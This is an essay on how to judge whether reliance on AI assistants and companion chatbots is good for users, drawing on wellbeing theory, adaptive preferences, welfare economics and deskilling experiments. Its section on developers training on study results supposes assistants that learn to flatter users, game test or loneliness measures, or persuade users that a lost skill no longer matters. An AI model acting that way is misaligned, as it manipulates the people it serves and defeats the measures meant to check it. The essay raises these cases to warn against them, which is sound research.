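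The first condition also has a harsh consequence for some users of companion chatbots. Suppose the man who talks to a chatbot each evening is happy partly because he believes it is fond of him. If he would think the evenings worthless once he knew it wasn't, then on Sumner's theory they added nothing to his wellbeing, however much he enjoyed them. Petersen uses a similar case, in which a hospital visitor only pretends to like a patient, to argue that such happiness should still count somewhat toward wellbeing. That seems right, though it is also reasonable to want the man to know what he is talking to.

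### Guilt about harmless reliance

Researchers who doubt only favourable reports will overestimate harm, because users' disapproval can also rest on a mistake. Suppose a fifth analyst codes as well as she did a year ago, and the assistant saves her five hours a week, but she feels guilty whenever she opens it. If she feels guilty because she believes she is losing her skill, she is wrong about the facts, as the first analyst was. Her disapproval should then carry little weight until she has seen her results.

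She may still feel guilty afterwards. Perhaps she thinks using the assistant is a kind of cheating, or wants to be able to say her work is her own. If so, she knows the facts and is making a value judgement, like the second analyst. A test that finds no loss of skill can't show that she is wrong to mind.

The guilt is also bad for her in itself. Petersen describes someone who points a gun at you, counts to ten, and walks away. The gun was a toy, so your terror depended on a false belief, but it would be strange to deny that the experience was bad for you. Similarly, the analyst's guilt makes her working day worse even if she has nothing to feel guilty about, which is a good reason to show her the results.

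### If some goods count anyway

Railton accepts that a fully informed person might want a life that others find unappealing. Suppose the man learns everything relevant about his situation and is still content to speak only to a chatbot. Objective theories allow us to say that his life lacks something important. On *objective-list theories*, for example, goods such as friendship and knowledge make a life better whether or not the person cares about them.

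The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central *capabilities*, which are things that people should have a real opportunity to do or be. They include affiliation, which covers living with other people and caring about them, and practical reason, which covers forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it. Because these are opportunities, a man who chooses an evening alone over seeing his friends still has the capability for affiliation, though he may lose it if he no longer has anyone to call.

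The best argument for such lists is that people can get used to having very little. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that their sense of wellbeing can then be higher than their circumstances warrant. If only satisfaction mattered, teaching people to want less would be as good as improving their circumstances.

The main objection is that the list may have nothing to do with the person whose life is being judged. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, desire-based theories appeal to the intuition that the goals we use to judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. Whoever writes the list may also favour their own way of living. The economist Bernheim suspects this bias in colleagues who treat people's long-term plans as their true interests. He wonders whether successful workaholics just want everyone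 else to be like them. Researchers have spent years acquiring difficult skills, so they might also overrate the importance of keeping them.

The two kinds of theory differ less about AI than one might expect. Skill in Python is not on any plausible list of basic goods, so an objective theory gives little reason to overrule the second analyst. Friendship is on most lists, and most people who know the facts also want friends. Railton expects people with similar constitutions and circumstances to have similar interests, so even on his view a researcher has reason to look more closely when the man says he needs nobody, but not to assume he is wrong.

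### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster uses the story to raise a problem for theories that judge people's good by what they want. If the fox never gets the grapes, he seems to lose nothing, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them. Elster calls preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*. According to LibreTexts, Elster holds that the change happens without the person's awareness, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

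The fourth analyst may be like the fox. Perhaps she tried to write a script, found that she couldn't, and then began to say that coding by hand was a waste of time. But she may simply have changed her mind. Perhaps she had already become more interested in what the figures meant than in the code that produced them, and let the skill go because she no longer wanted it.

If a user stopped caring about coding only after she lost the skill, that is some evidence of sour grapes. How she would feel about getting the skill back without effort is better evidence. If she would be delighted, her indifference probably came from the loss, but if she still wouldn't care, she has probably changed her mind.

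It also matters whether she is honest about the past. The fox tells himself the grapes are sour when they may be sweet. The analyst makes the same mistake if she insists she never enjoyed programming when her old emails show that she did. She avoids it if she says she loved programming, lost it and no longer minds.

It can be reasonable to stop minding a loss. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster quotes, by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. This is most convincing when the loss is permanent. The analyst could probably relearn much of her Python with practice, so by accepting the loss she may be giving up a skill she could still have.

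In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which is mainly about women in poor countries, the philosopher Serene Khader warns against discounting people's preferences too readily. An outsider who sees a woman put up with a bad arrangement may conclude that she doesn't know her own worth, when she is accepting one loss to avoid a greater one. Khader treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones. She wants outsiders to work out with the person whether a preference meets these criteria.

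By this standard, forgetting Python is little cause for concern. Khader's warning also applies to an analyst whose manager now expects twice as many reports. Her preference for the assistant may be a sensible response to her workload, and anyone who wants to help her should start there.

### Setting aside only proven misunderstandings

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what those people choose, so they need a way to deal with mistaken choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose setting aside choices that a person makes while misunderstanding the options and respecting the rest. They want evidence of the misunderstanding beyond the choice looking foolish to someone else, such as a simple test showing that the person ignored critical information.

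In a later paper, Bernheim calls a choice a mistake when the person misunderstands their options and would choose differently if they understood them. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but now wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow box, and chooses it because she prefers bananas to apples. She has misunderstood her options, but if she also prefers pears to apples, she would choose the yellow box anyway, so her choice is not a mistake.

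Regret alone doesn't meet these conditions. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may only have changed her mind. But if she says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified a misunderstanding. A user who regrets sending a message that Claude drafted may also have understood it perfectly well and felt differently the next day.

The first analyst is a good test of the proposal because she overestimated the time she saved and so misunderstood what she was choosing. If she would still keep the assistant to save one hour, her choice stands. If she would cancel it, the researcher should follow that informed choice instead of her earlier one.

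Bernheim and Rangel, however, define a misunderstanding in terms of information the person already had. Norma had looked in the boxes, but nobody had timed the analyst's work, so the analyst's earlier choice may have been reasonable given what she knew. This makes little difference to what she should do now, because once she has the timings she can choose again with better information.

The method can also put a price on a misunderstanding. Bernheim describes the same investment in two ways, as $10 growing by 6% a day for 15 days and as a promise of $24 in 15 days. Someone who would pay different amounts for the two, and who fails a quiz on compound interest, has probably misunderstood the first. If *p* is the most she would pay under the confusing description and *q* the most she would pay under the clear one, then:

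greatest possible loss = |*q* − *p*|

Suppose the first analyst would pay up to $50 a month for the assistant when she believes it saves five hours a week, but only $15 once she knows it saves one. Her misunderstanding could cost her up to $35 a month. The description that corrects her belief has to include everything else she likes about the assistant, such as finding the work less tiring, or the calculation will exaggerate her loss.

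This proposal suits the first analyst, but it can't settle the fourth analyst's case. She understood her options both when she chose to work out problems herself and when she later chose not to. Bernheim and Rangel call one option unambiguously better only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They accept that the comparison may have no clear answer when informed choices conflict.

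Bernheim and Rangel also conclude that choices about choices deserve no automatic priority. Suppose the analyst calmly decides on Sunday that she should use the assistant less, then uses it all day on Thursday. Sunday's decision isn't necessarily her real view, because she may have forgotten how tired she gets by Thursday. She could try to choose between the two views, but she would be making that choice at a particular time too, and she could ask why it should have the last word. If they are right, reflective endorsement deserves more weight when reflection brings in relevant facts or goals that the person would otherwise have overlooked, but not just because she was calm.

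The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would allow more exceptions. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, he proposes a working presumption in favour of people's informed and unbiased choices about their own lives. Evidence that a choice makes someone's life go badly could override that presumption, for example if people die early and get far too little in return. Bernheim's reply to this kind of argument is that economic research has never shown anyone's ultimate goals to be mistaken, only their beliefs about how to reach them. Bernheim's stricter rule seems right for the loss of a coding skill. Sunstein's exception has more appeal when someone stops taking medicine on a chatbot's advice, although that person has probably misunderstood something too.

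### Is judging the assistant's work like navigating by the stars?

Sharma and colleagues compare harmless losses of skill to losing celestial navigation while gaining GPS. They make an exception for skills that people need to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Losing the ability to write scripts is probably harmless as long as the analyst can count on having the assistant, but losing the ability to judge them may not be.

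Most drivers can't check the satellites either, but they soon notice if GPS sends them the wrong way. An insurance script that slightly underprices flood cover still runs and produces sensible-looking numbers, so nobody may notice the error until the claims arrive. The exception therefore applies if the analyst is the only person who checks such scripts, because she needs to be able to judge them to know whether her figures are correct.

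But the analyst doesn't have to check the scripts herself. Sharma and colleagues discuss a patient who depends on a doctor both for treatment and for understanding their own health. This creates a risk of disempowerment, but the patient isn't disempowered if the doctor does what the patient would consider in their interest. Medicine reduces the risk partly by training doctors in ethics. The company could similarly have a second programmer review the scripts or compare their results with past claims. With good checks, the analyst loses little by being unable to judge the code. But if all her colleagues have stopped coding too, the reviewer may be no better at judging it than she is.

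People who lose the ability to write code may also struggle to keep the ability to judge it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with AI fell furthest behind those without it on questions about finding errors. They were learning something new, so this doesn't show that experienced programmers lose the ability to judge code when they stop writing it. It is still a reason to test the two abilities separately.

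For the man with the chatbot, the skill at risk might be moral judgement. Suppose he asks it each evening whether his brother treated him unfairly and whether he ought to forgive him. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so if he loses the ability to decide such things, a more accurate chatbot can't replace it in the way that GPS replaces navigating by the stars. Their study looked at single conversations, so it would probably have missed a gradual loss.

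### When other people bear the cost

The case for deferring to users is strongest when the consequences fall on them. Bernheim argues that my views about my life are paramount because it is my life. This reasoning doesn't extend to a doctor's views about her patients' lives.

Suppose one of the Polish doctors knows that she finds fewer adenomas without AI than she used to, and accepts this because the system makes her work easier. The patients she examines when it is switched off have not agreed to this. Her approval is relevant to whether she enjoys her job, but her patients' outcomes should decide whether she may work this way. Those outcomes could still favour the AI: if it finds enough additional growths when it is on, patients as a whole may be better off even though her unaided work has got worse. The hospital would then have good reason to keep it switched on and to have a plan for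 when it fails.

The same applies to the second analyst, though less is at stake. She has accepted losing her own skill in exchange for an hour with her son, but she can't accept a wrong premium on a customer's behalf or decide alone that a colleague should spend his afternoon correcting her scripts.

Not everyone affected should have a veto. The man's brother may be hurt that the calls have stopped, and the man should take this into account, but he doesn't owe his brother a nightly call the way a doctor owes her patient a competent examination. The analyst's employer has a stronger claim, because it pays her partly to keep the work going during an outage. It could reasonably ask her to practise coding without the assistant a few times a year, even if she is right that she would be happy never to write another script.

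## How could a study settle a disagreement?

The four analysts with the same test results needed different responses, but a researcher who had only their scores and first answers could not have told them apart. The researcher would also need *re-asking after disclosure*, which means showing people their own measured results and then asking again whether they endorse their reliance. No study of AI users seems to have combined all these steps, though researchers have tried most of them separately.

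### Before anyone takes a test

The researcher should first ask participants which abilities and outcomes they want to keep, then measure those. One analyst may want to be able to write a script during an outage, while another may only want to know whether her figures are right. The man with the evening chatbot might name regular calls with his brother.

Asking early also creates a record. If an analyst says in January that she wants to keep her coding skills and in June that they never mattered to her, the researcher will know that her view has changed. Asking her in January how much skill she would give up to save an hour a week helps too, because she does not yet have a result to defend.

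Next, the researcher asks the user whether relying on the assistant is good for her overall, and has her predict her results in the units the test uses. She might expect to save five hours a week and to finish 15 of 20 exercises without help. She then takes a first test without the assistant. If she skipped it, a low score in June could mean either that she had lost the skill or that she had never had it.

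### Assigning how people use the assistant

For the next three months, the researcher could randomly assign the analysts to different versions of the assistant. One group would use it as usual, and another would get a version that gives hints and comments on the analyst's own attempt before it writes any code. This may be more practical than asking some analysts to give up the assistant, because those most attached to it would probably refuse, as some of METR's developers did.

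*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains why ordinary usage records can't provide the same information. AI companies' records cover millions of conversations, but they mostly capture people using skills they already have (what Fan calls the *stock*). They don't show whether anyone is acquiring new skills (*formation*). Experiments can test for that, but they have had about a thousand participants at most. Fan calls this mismatch the *stock–formation gap* and proposes to close it by linking people's chat records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI.

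If people chose how to use the assistant, linking the records would still not show what causes what, because analysts who ask for explanations may already be better programmers. A company that saw their higher scores and made everyone read explanations could be wasting its analysts' time. Randomly assigning people to different ways of using the assistant avoids this problem.

Even then, the researcher controls only what the assistant offers, which Fan distinguishes from the thinking the person ends up doing. An analyst with the hint version could click through the hints until the code appears, and one with the ordinary version could check every line. Three of the experiments Fan reviews randomly assigned the kind of help people got, but none controlled how people divided the thinking with the AI. The researcher should therefore also read the chat logs to see whether the hint version changed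 how people worked.

Sorting those logs also introduces error. In a pilot, Fan classified written descriptions of work tasks by their leading verbs. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the verb method's labels matched theirs only moderately (0.49). Such mistakes would make any link between how people use AI and their skill look weaker than it is.

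Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would take thousands of participants. With two groups of a hundred analysts, the smallest difference a study could reliably detect is about 0.4 standard deviations. The insurance company could learn a good deal about how its analysts respond to their results, but it would need to join other firms to detect a small average loss of skill.

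### Showing people their results and asking again

At the end of the three months, everyone does a new set of exercises without the assistant, and six weeks later they do another set. The researcher then shows each analyst her results beside her predictions. An analyst might see that she expected to finish 15 exercises but finished 9, and expected to save five hours a week but saved one. The researcher asks each analyst to explain her results in her own words, to check that she understands them, and then repeats the question from January in the same wording.

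Some analysts will change their answer for no particular reason. To measure how many, the researcher should ask a randomly chosen half the question again before they see their results, and the other half after they see theirs. If 10% of those asked before have stopped endorsing their reliance, the researcher should subtract 10 percentage points from the share who stopped in the other half when estimating the effect of seeing the results.

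The interviewer should be independent of the assistant. If the assistant asked the questions, it could present a lost skill as unimportant, and people who are fond of it might not want to criticise it directly. The analysts' manager would also be a poor choice, because few people will tell their manager that they can no longer code. Fan similarly wants researchers, not the teachers who give grades, to control the measurements in a study of students.

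### An example with 200 users

Suppose 200 analysts complete the study with an assistant, and 150 of them endorse their reliance at the start. On the tests without the assistant, 60 of the 150 show a reliable loss, meaning a fall too large to put down to ordinary variation in scores. All 200 then see their results and answer again (the numbers are invented):

| | People | Endorse before | Endorse after |
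|---|---|---|---|
| **Endorsed at first, reliable loss** | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| **Endorsed at first, no reliable loss** | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Did not endorse at first** | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 200 | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) |

Thirty people changed their minds: 25 withdrew their endorsement and 5 gave it for the first time. The fall of ten percentage points reflects only the net loss of 20 endorsements.

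The 25 who withdrew their approval seem to have based it on a false belief. Their earlier answers can show whether they did. If an analyst wanted to keep her coding skills and predicted that she had kept them, the result contradicted a belief her approval depended on. If she had predicted the loss accurately, she learned nothing new about her skill, and may have withdrawn her approval because she was embarrassed or because the timings disappointed her.

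Of the 35 who still endorse their reliance, some predicted the loss and had already accepted it, and some never listed coding among the things they wanted to keep. Others wanted to keep it, wrongly predicted that they had, and now say it doesn't matter. Their answers deserve a follow-up question, such as whether they would take the skill back if doing so took no effort. It would be a mistake to classify all 35 as either deceiving themselves or having made an informed choice.

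The 90 got no bad news about their skills, so their continued approval is only weak evidence that they would still approve if they did. Some of them may have learned that they save less time than they thought and decided that it was still enough.

The five who came to approve of relying on AI may have felt guilty because they wrongly believed they had lost skills. The other 45 still disapprove, perhaps because they did lose skills or because they want their work to be their own.

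Which percentage to report depends on the question. Of the 150 people who originally endorsed their reliance on AI, only 25, or 17%, stopped endorsing it after disclosure. Among the 60 who had lost skills, 42% did. The second percentage is more useful for judging how far to trust an endorsement from someone who has lost skills.

### When the test is wrong

The number 60 is itself uncertain. Suppose scores on the coding test run from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.6. If an analyst takes two versions of the test and her skill hasn't changed, chance alone will make the scores differ. The standard deviation of that difference is

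15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 13.4 points

Chance would produce a fall of more than 22 points (1.645 × 13.4) only 5% of the time, so the researcher calls any such fall a reliable loss.

This rule will miss many real losses. Suppose everyone who lost skill lost 29 points, which is a lot. Bad luck or good luck on the day still moves their scores, and the test will detect about 70% of them. If *L* is the number of endorsers who really lost skill, the number the test identifies is

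0.70 × *L* + 0.05 × (150 − *L*) = 60

This gives an *L* of about 81. About 56 or 57 of the 60 would then have a real loss, and three or four would not. Another 24 people with a real loss would be among the 90 whom the researcher had reassured. Disclosure can therefore create false beliefs as well as correct them.

Regression to the mean adds to the problem. People with unusually high scores have usually had some good luck, which is unlikely to repeat itself, so their next score tends to be closer to the average. Suppose the average is 60 and an analyst scores 90 in January. With a reliability of 0.6, the best guess for her next score is

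60 + 0.6 × (90 − 60) = 78

She will probably drop about 12 points even if her skill is unchanged, and her chance of falling by more than 22 points is about 20%, not 5%. For the same reason, an analyst who scored 30 in January should rise to about 42, which could hide a real loss. The study would therefore tend to overstate losses among its best programmers and understate them among its weakest.

If everyone took two tests in January and two in June, averaging each pair would raise the reliability from 0.6 to 0.75. The researcher should also show people a range instead of a verdict. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are safer, because luck affects each group about equally. But they give only the average effect of an assistant, and cannot show that it caused a particular analyst's loss, which might have come from spending the spring writing reports.

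### Do results change people's minds?

The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), which compared two ways of teaching physics to 149 Harvard students. In one class, students tried problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. In the other, they listened to a polished lecture with the same handouts and solutions. The groups swapped methods for the next class. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test.

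Students felt they had learned 0.56 standard deviations less in the active classes than in the lectures, but they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher. Their feelings and scores differed in direction, as they do for recruits who prefer the worse training method. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 called the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the struggle as a sign that they weren't learning. Users of an assistant that removes the struggle could misjudge their learning in the same way.

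The interviewers then showed the 17 students the study's results, and 14 said this would change how they studied. That is encouraging for the idea of asking users again after showing them results, but the students saw results for the whole group, not their own, and nobody checked whether they did study differently. The students may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

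In another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester explaining the evidence on active learning, including how feelings of learning can mislead. By the end of the semester, more than 65% of students said they now thought active learning was more effective than they had before, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favourably towards it. The study had no comparison class without the talk, so a semester of active learning may have persuaded them by itself.

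This mismatch does not always occur. In a later experiment, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned *more* in active sessions. They were further along in their education, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. Researchers studying AI should therefore measure what users believe rather than assume that users mistake ease for learning.

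### Feedback on how people use AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback changes what AI users do. Their 704 participants practised fractions and then took a six-question test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave a complete answer only if they asked for one. After each practice problem, some received feedback on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their own practice and what to notice next time. Some earned more points for using less help. They got 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no more than guidance, and 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer.

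| | Problems where people asked for the answer | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | – | 65% |
| **AI only** | 18% | 62% |
| **AI with feedback** | 13% | 67% |
| **AI with points** | 15% | 58% |
| **AI with both** | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for an answer and raised their odds of solving a test question by about half. The evidence is modest because the researchers used one-sided tests and the 95% interval for test scores just includes no effect. People with feedback did about as well as people who had never had AI.

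Feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one answer with feedback as with AI alone. But after asking for one, people asked for the next 56% of the time with feedback and 70% of the time without it.

Participants also predicted their scores before the test, and Maier and colleagues found no significant evidence that feedback made these predictions more accurate. People can therefore change what they do without knowing themselves any better, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that someone has understood their own results. The test came right after practice, and nobody asked participants whether they endorsed their reliance on AI.

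### Letting people find out for themselves

An analyst who reads that the assistant saves her one hour still has to imagine working without it. She could instead try working without it for a few weeks. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar experiment, in which economists paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Compared with people who stayed, those who left spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They reported higher wellbeing but knew less about the news.

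Allcott and colleagues also measured how much money people would want in return for giving up Facebook, which is close to measuring how strongly they endorse using it. After four weeks away, people valued Facebook less and used it less afterwards. They may have overvalued it before because they did not know what life without it would be like. But the break may also have weakened a habit, so that they wanted Facebook less without having learned anything. Asking them what they had expected and what had surprised them would help separate these explanations.

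In the nearest equivalent with chatbots, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Most participants used AI mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

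Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for 14 days. This group also saw more people in person, and it was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, two weeks after the ban ended. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. The analyst may have started asking the assistant for help instead of the colleague at the next desk, without ever thinking of the assistant as company.

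The effects are small, and the ban did not significantly change people's mood or broader wellbeing. The study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it provides little evidence about those who would refuse. When participants described how their social lives had changed, 42% reported little or no change and 42% reported an improvement.

Reports and records also disagreed at the follow-up. People who had given up AI for 14 days reported using it much less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Those records came from only 326 people and may have been too variable to reveal one. Still, a researcher who had only the survey would have concluded that the break had changed people's habits.

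No published study seems to have repeated Allcott's comparison with chatbots by measuring both wellbeing and the value people place on access, before and after a break. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) is the registration for a similar French trial that would add AI use instead of removing it. The researchers planned to ask half of 10,000 people to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days. They would measure loneliness, meals eaten alone, meetings with friends and relatives, and how much people would want to be paid to give up personal use of AI for a week. If daily conversations raised that amount while making people lonelier, the trial would find the kind of disagreement that matters for the man with the chatbot. The researchers don't appear to have published results yet.

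### How the study could mislead

How researchers describe people's results can steer their answers. "You have lost half your skill" and "you can still do half the tasks, and you save an hour a week" could describe the same analyst, but they invite different answers. The feedback on fractions also went beyond the facts by explaining what asking for answers meant for people's practice. This is reasonable if the aim is to help people learn, but researchers studying endorsement need to know what people would conclude for themselves. One solution is to assign different wordings at random. If 25 of 60 people withdraw their endorsement after one wording and 10 of 60 after another, the answers reflect the wording more than the analysts' own views.

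The interview can steer people too. *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-led conversations designed to increase motivation for change among 2,719 social media users. Some of the conversations used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons to change. An interviewer who wants an honest answer about reliance on AI should avoid such techniques, or ask just as carefully about reasons to keep relying on it.

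Shame is a particular risk, because an analyst who is asked "Do you still think it is acceptable to depend on AI?" can easily guess the expected answer. She might withdraw her endorsement in the interview without changing her mind. Private answers and neutral wording would help, as would asking again a month later, when the embarrassment has worn off.

Short trials can miss effects that take longer to appear. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for 14 days felt no more competent or in control of their lives than the other group when the ban ended, but they did two weeks later. Loneliness also fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. A three-month study of analysts could miss the loss of a skill that takes two years to fade, or make a rough first month without the assistant look like lasting harm. Longer trials are expensive, and so are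 the large ones needed to detect small effects. A later social media trial had about 35,000 participants, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025). A cheaper option is to contact the same analysts once a year for another test and interview.

### When developers train on the results

If the assistant's developer begins training new versions to do well on the study, any single measure could improve without users being better off.

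If the developer trains the assistant for endorsement, it may learn to flatter, since people give higher ratings to advice that takes their side. If the developer trains it for users' scores on tests taken without AI, it may drill users on the kinds of exercises on the test, or withhold code from an analyst who doesn't want to learn. A companion chatbot trained for low loneliness scores may convince the man that it is his close friend, which would change his answers on the scale without getting him to call his brother.

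Reducing AI use is no safer as a target. In the fractions experiment, the points made people less likely to use the assistant at all, but their scores did not improve. A developer that aimed only to reduce requests for help would have counted this as a success.

Even endorsement after disclosure could be misleading. If an assistant spent months telling analysts that coding is no longer necessary, more of the 60 people with a reliable loss would keep their endorsement after seeing their results, though they would be no better at coding or better informed. The researcher therefore needs the January record of what the analysts wanted to keep, and the developer shouldn't control that record.

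Developers can still use such measures to find problems, but they should leave some out of training and let outside researchers choose new tests after a version is finished. If users' approval rises while the measures left out of training stay flat or fall, the developer has probably done little to improve users' skills or wellbeing.

### Why one score is not enough

It is tempting to combine everything into a single reliance score. Suppose the company rates each analyst's endorsement and unaided performance from 0 to 100 and takes the average:

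| | Endorsement | Unaided performance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First analyst** | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| **Second analyst** | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| **Third analyst** | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The first analyst may not know how much she has forgotten, and the second may feel guilty about a harmless habit. Averaging each person's endorsement and performance scores hides both problems. The average would also stay the same if a new version of the assistant raised everyone's endorsement by ten points and lowered their performance by ten.

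Averaging two coding tests makes sense because both measure the same skill and some of their errors cancel out. But endorsement and performance measure different things, so the gap between them is not just error. Averaging them equally also treats ten points of endorsement as worth ten points of performance. An analyst who wants the time with her son would reject that weighting, and so might an employer who needs someone to code during an outage. The company would learn more from a table like the one for the 200 users, which keeps the measures separate and counts the people whose scores conflict.
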